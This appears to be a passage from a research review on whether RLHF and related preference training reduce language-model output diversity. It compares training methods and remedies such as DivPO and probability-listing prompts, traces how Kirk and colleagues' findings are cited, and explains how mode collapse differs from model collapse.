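GRPO did better than SFT on news with both models, but its gap between Reddit and news was much smaller than SFT's with Llama and larger with OLMo. PPO followed the same pattern. After PPO, Llama did 15 points better on news than on Reddit, while OLMo's gap was 6.5 points. Kirk and colleagues' results were similarly mixed, so their claim that RLHF does better on unfamiliar inputs has held up better than their claim that it loses less performance when inputs change.

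The choice of training data often mattered more than the algorithm. The highest news score, 83.4%, came from plain SFT of Llama on news summaries written by a larger model. Karouzos and colleagues found that training on such synthetic data caused mode collapse, and describe the result as a trade-off between generalisation and diversity. "Generalisation" has a looser meaning here than in Kirk and colleagues' paper, because these models had trained on news. An AI judge may also favour AI-written summaries over human ones.

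Evidence from outside preference training is consistent with Kirk and colleagues' result on generalisation. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), models trained with RL coped with new rules and visual conditions in tasks such as navigation, while SFT models appeared to memorise the rules they had seen. The RL models still needed SFT first to stabilise their output format. The rewards depended on task outcomes, so these experiments support a claim about RL in general more than one about human feedback. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) adds that SFT on a stronger model's outputs sometimes matches or beats RL, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the remaining gap.

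### Remedies and their cost

One way to recover diversity is to change which answers DPO learns from, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. Ordinary DPO contrasts the highest-scoring answer in a pool with the lowest. Their method, DivPO, contrasts the most unusual high-scoring answer with the most common low-scoring one.

DivPO was tested by asking Llama 3.1 8B for five words that might appear in a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but the reward model scored them 6.4% lower. The diversity gain was much smaller in complete stories. When the original Llama model turned the lists into paragraphs, DivPO's stories contained about 15% more distinct words than DPO's and scored about 2% lower. A newer method trains one model to answer in several numbered roles and rewards good answers that differ from those of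 the other roles. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), this method reached a Sentence-BERT diversity of 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best DivPO model, and scored 7 points higher on general ability tests.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards to cancel the reference model's preferences. In the three-answer example at β = 0.05, raising B's reward from 0.9 to about 1.026 would make A and B equally likely. On creative questions, the better of their two versions beat GRPO on reward (1.60 against 1.32, measured by a reward model not used in training) and on EAD (0.57 against 0.50). Both scored 0.193 on diversity of meaning, below the starting model's 0.220.

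Zhang and colleagues increase diversity without further training by asking a model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. With Tulu 3, asking this way recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem alone, but the change they tested was turning off Think's reasoning, which didn't restore diversity. The Tulu result suggests that the model still has much of its variety and that a different prompt can bring it out.

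Asking for probabilities may add little variety. When people rated pairs of jokes for variety on a scale from 1 to 4, Zhang and colleagues' method scored 3.01, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and separate requests scored 1.83. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar comparison on simple questions with many correct answers. Across 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the possibilities when asked to list them all and 84% when also asked for probabilities.

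## How the finding is cited, and why it is mistaken for model collapse

Before Kirk and colleagues' study, much of the discussion of mode collapse in language models was based on a blog post about a model that turned out not to have been trained with RLHF. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer to this question. Even at temperature 1, it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci's choices were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42.

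A low effective temperature did not seem to explain this. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the answers became incoherent without first becoming usefully varied. janus also rewrote sentences in the middle of an answer and let the model continue. The model usually returned to the same ending, once word for word.

The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". janus removed those words after several sources reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and apologised for contributing to a "misinformation cascade". OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. janus still thought that RLHF could cause mode collapse, and pointed to an over-trained summarisation model from Stiennon and colleagues' work that forced posts into one template that included misspellings.

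Other researchers at Conjecture, the company where janus had worked, then tried text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It did not strongly favour 97. On some prompts the base model's probabilities were the most concentrated, and the researchers saw no consistent pattern across models. But they used only a few prompts, mostly requests for random numbers, and measured probabilities for only the next token. One reader objected that a model can vary the wording of each sentence and still end every story with a wedding.

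Some writers had already treated the loss of diversity as settled. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls mode collapse after reinforcement learning "pretty well-understood", apparently based on janus's post. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives better evidence, citing four earlier studies in which reinforcement learning reduced diversity and OpenAI's finding that RLHF made GPT-4's stated probabilities less accurate.

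Kirk and colleagues supplied the controlled comparison that this dispute lacked. They knew how their summarisation models had been trained, and they scored whole outputs instead of single tokens. In their main text, they cite janus's post as speculation and do not mention the correction. They apply the term "mode collapse" to similarity across different inputs, where their evidence is weak. But janus's questions about bugs and random numbers concern repeated answers to one prompt, where Kirk and colleagues found the large drop in diversity. Their results therefore support the post better than their use of the term suggests.

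### How citations drift

The abstract is partly responsible for how the finding is cited. The reported drop in diversity comes from summarisation alone, but the abstract introduces experiments on both summarisation and instruction following, then reports that RLHF reduces diversity "across a variety of measures". Someone who reads only the abstract would reasonably assume that diversity fell on both tasks.

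Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) generalise the finding in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*. They write that reinforcement learning with preference or alignment objectives "consistently" reduces diversity compared with SFT and other methods, across "lexical, syntactic, semantic, and conceptual dimensions". They cite Kirk and colleagues together with three other papers, so they don't attribute all four dimensions to any one paper. But "consistently" conflicts with the null result on instruction following. The list also omits logical diversity, the only kind that Kirk and colleagues found unchanged in LLaMA's summaries.

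The same paper credits Kirk and colleagues with proposing the three diversity scores, which actually came from earlier work. Zhang, Yue and colleagues applied the scores to a 7-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. All three scores, measured on 32 answers to each of 300 training prompts, fell steadily. This is new evidence that reinforcement learning narrows output, but the reward was of a different kind, so the result can't replace evidence about human feedback.

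*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Kirk and colleagues as one of two sources for a loss of "semantic diversity and creativity". They measured semantic diversity but not creativity, and some of the variety they counted may have been mistakes.

Karouzos and colleagues write in their introduction that trained models produce "more uniform outputs than their base counterparts", and cite Kirk and colleagues for summarisation, but that study compared RLHF models with SFT models. Karouzos and colleagues' own experiments support the claim, and their related-work section describes the earlier study correctly. The error still matters to anyone deciding which training stage to change, because it attributes to RLHF any loss of diversity that SFT had already caused.

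Skobelev and colleagues cite the finding accurately in one sentence. They name the algorithm, limit the result to summarisation, and add that the study found no meaningful differences for instruction following. Lanchantin and colleagues are less precise. They write that RLHF reduces diversity "along several linguistic axes", which is fair, but they leave out the task. In the same sentence, they also cite evidence about people writing with a model's help, which is a different question.

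### One repetitive model or many similar writers

Suppose ten chatbots can each tell only one joke, and each joke is different. Each chatbot repeats itself, but people who use different chatbots hear different jokes. If all ten instead draw at random from the same hundred jokes, none is especially repetitive, but switching between them doesn't add any variety.

Kirk and colleagues studied how much one model repeats itself, not homogenisation, in which texts by many people or models become more alike. Their result suggests how homogenisation could happen, since two people who give an RLHF model the same post may get almost the same summary. But people word their requests differently, edit what they receive and use different models, so the size of the effect on a population would have to be measured separately.

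Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to linking the two. People wrote argumentative essays with GPT-3 (a base model), with InstructGPT (a version tuned on human feedback), or with no model. InstructGPT made different authors' essays more alike and reduced their variety of words and content. GPT-3 had no statistically significant effect. The text people wrote themselves was no less varied, so the loss came mainly from InstructGPT's contributions.

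The contrast between GPT-3 and InstructGPT suggests that tuning had an effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for several models, including text-davinci-002, that were not all trained the same way. The experiment also compares a tuned model with a base model, so SFT could account for some or all of the difference.

Skobelev and colleagues describe two further experiments with a similar result. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. In the other, by Anderson and colleagues, ChatGPT users produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, than users of another creativity tool, but the ideas differed less from user to user. Each writer may gain from AI help even as the group's work becomes less varied, so individuals have little reason to stop using it.

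Sourati and colleagues (2026) analysed over 880,000 texts from seven datasets and linked the use of language models as writing assistants to a decline in linguistic diversity. When models polished or rewrote texts, the core content survived but the styles converged. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, so a typical text's distance from the average shrank by about 11% to 29%. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the study, adds that this convergence could hide clues to a writer's identity, personality and mental health. Kirk and colleagues' Sentence-BERT score, which mostly reflects topic, would probably have missed much of the change in style. Comparing texts before and after rewriting also does not show which stage of training is responsible.

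The evidence for similarity between models is more contested. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and also resemble one another. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes this pattern as spanning dozens of models. In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" formed just two clusters.

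Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed that example and did not find the two clusters, whether they plotted the answers, grouped them by algorithm or had a language model label what each one compared time to. They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline for similarity. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. Some of the effect remained after the reanalysis, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

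This objection does not apply to Kirk and colleagues' main result. They compared SFT and RLHF models on the same posts, so the shared subject raised similarity for both. A comparable test of homogenisation would measure the similarity between different models' answers against the similarity between different people's answers to the same prompts.

### What model collapse is

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), in *The Curse of Recursion*, define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models produces outputs that pollute the next generation's training data. Early on, models lose information about rare cases. Later, they blend distinct parts of the original data and end up with a distribution that barely resembles it, often with very small variance.

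Model collapse happens mainly because every training set is finite. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of them mentions the disease. A second model trained only on those sentences could not learn about it, and neither could any later model trained only on its predecessor's output. Each model also fits its training data imperfectly, which adds further errors.

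In the simplest version of this process, where each generation exactly copies the frequencies in the previous generation's sample, only one outcome eventually remains. An outcome that started at 30% has a 30% chance of being the one that remains. Unlike in RLHF, this happens without any preference or reward.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, the smallest of the models that Kirk and colleagues later used, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own outputs. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* reports that the damage was minor when the researchers kept some of the original data. In Kirk and colleagues' study, by contrast, RLHF made summaries more uniform but, by GPT-4's judgement, better.

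| | Mode collapse after RLHF | Model collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training favours the outputs that score highest | Models learn from earlier models' outputs, and errors build up |
| Training rounds | One is enough | Several generations of models |
| What is lost | Acceptable alternative outputs, often while quality improves | Rare cases first, then accuracy about the original data |
| Remedy | Reward or prompt for varied outputs | Keep human-written data and add to it |

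How serious model collapse is depends heavily on the factor in the last row. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues called the process inevitable and its defects irreversible. The abstract of their later *Nature* article, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), refers more narrowly to "indiscriminate" use of generated content. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) confirmed in three experimental settings that models deteriorate when each generation's outputs replace all the real data. But in practice, human text remains available after a model is trained. If generated text accumulates alongside it, theory and experiments suggest that a model's average error on real data stays bounded.

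Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, conclude from this that the catastrophic scenarios are readily avoidable. (Three of them also wrote the 2024 paper, so they are partly assessing their own work.) But their conclusion covers average error, not variety, and a model can keep its average error low while losing things that seldom come up. They expect models to lose some rare cases and some distinct types of data even under realistic conditions, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

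### Why people confuse the two

The terms "mode collapse" and "model collapse" both come from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images or other data and a second tries to tell them from real examples. A GAN suffers mode collapse when the first network settles on a few outputs that reliably fool the second. janus borrowed the term for language models. Shumailov and colleagues write in a footnote that the same problem inspired "model collapse", because their models converge to a similar state. They first called it "model dementia", which would have been harder to confuse with mode collapse, but changed the name after readers objected that it trivialised the illness.

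The definitions overlap as well. In 28 papers on model collapse, Schaeffer and colleagues found eight meanings of the term. One is a loss of variance over successive generations, until a model produces almost the same thing every time. Another is the disappearance or blurring of distinct types of real data, which they note is "sometimes called 'Mode Collapse'". Someone who saw only the sixteen near-identical summaries from Kirk and colleagues' largest OPT model could easily conclude that it met the first definition. It doesn't, because RLHF narrowed the model's outputs in a single round of training, without any chain of models learning from one another.

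Papers on one phenomenon often cite work on the other. Skobelev and colleagues mention Shumailov and colleagues' work under the heading "Evidence of output mode collapse", and Karouzos and colleagues list it among mechanisms of lost diversity. Both papers describe it correctly, but a reader skimming the citations could think the two phenomena are the same.

At least one paper's title appears online with the wrong term. EleutherAI's website lists O'Mahony and colleagues' paper as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, while ICLR lists it as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Neither version of the abstract mentions training successive models on generated text, so "mode" is clearly the right word. The error misnames the phenomenon but does not involve Kirk and colleagues' paper, which no one is known to have cited for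 model collapse.

### How one could feed the other

Still, Lanchantin and colleagues warn that training another model on homogeneous outputs can lead to model collapse. Preference training makes some answers rare, and a finite training sample can then miss them. In the earlier three-answer example, the best policy at β = 0.05 cut answer B's probability from 30% to 7.5%, although B was almost as good as A. The chance that a training set of 20 sampled answers would not include B would rise from 0.08% to 21%.

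There is some evidence that narrowness passes from one model to the next. Zhang, Yue and colleagues built a detector that uses the similarity of a model's answers to guess whether a prompt was in its reinforcement-learning data. They also tested it on a model that had learned from the outputs of a reinforcement-trained one. Given one prompt from that training and one unseen prompt, the detector would rank them correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They take this as a sign that the second model partly inherited the first one's rigidity. Ordinary memorisation may explain some of the result, because a simpler test, based on how predictable each text is to the model, scored 70%. The result also covers only one step of inheritance, and model collapse would require the loss of diversity to grow over further generations.

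Kirk and colleagues did not test any of this, since they trained no new model on their RLHF models' outputs. However, the AlpacaFarm SFT model they used had been trained on answers from text-davinci-003, which had itself gone through RLHF. If those answers were already fairly uniform, the SFT model may have had little diversity left for RLHF to remove, which could also explain the null result on instruction following. Testing this explanation would require an SFT model trained on the same instructions with answers written by people.
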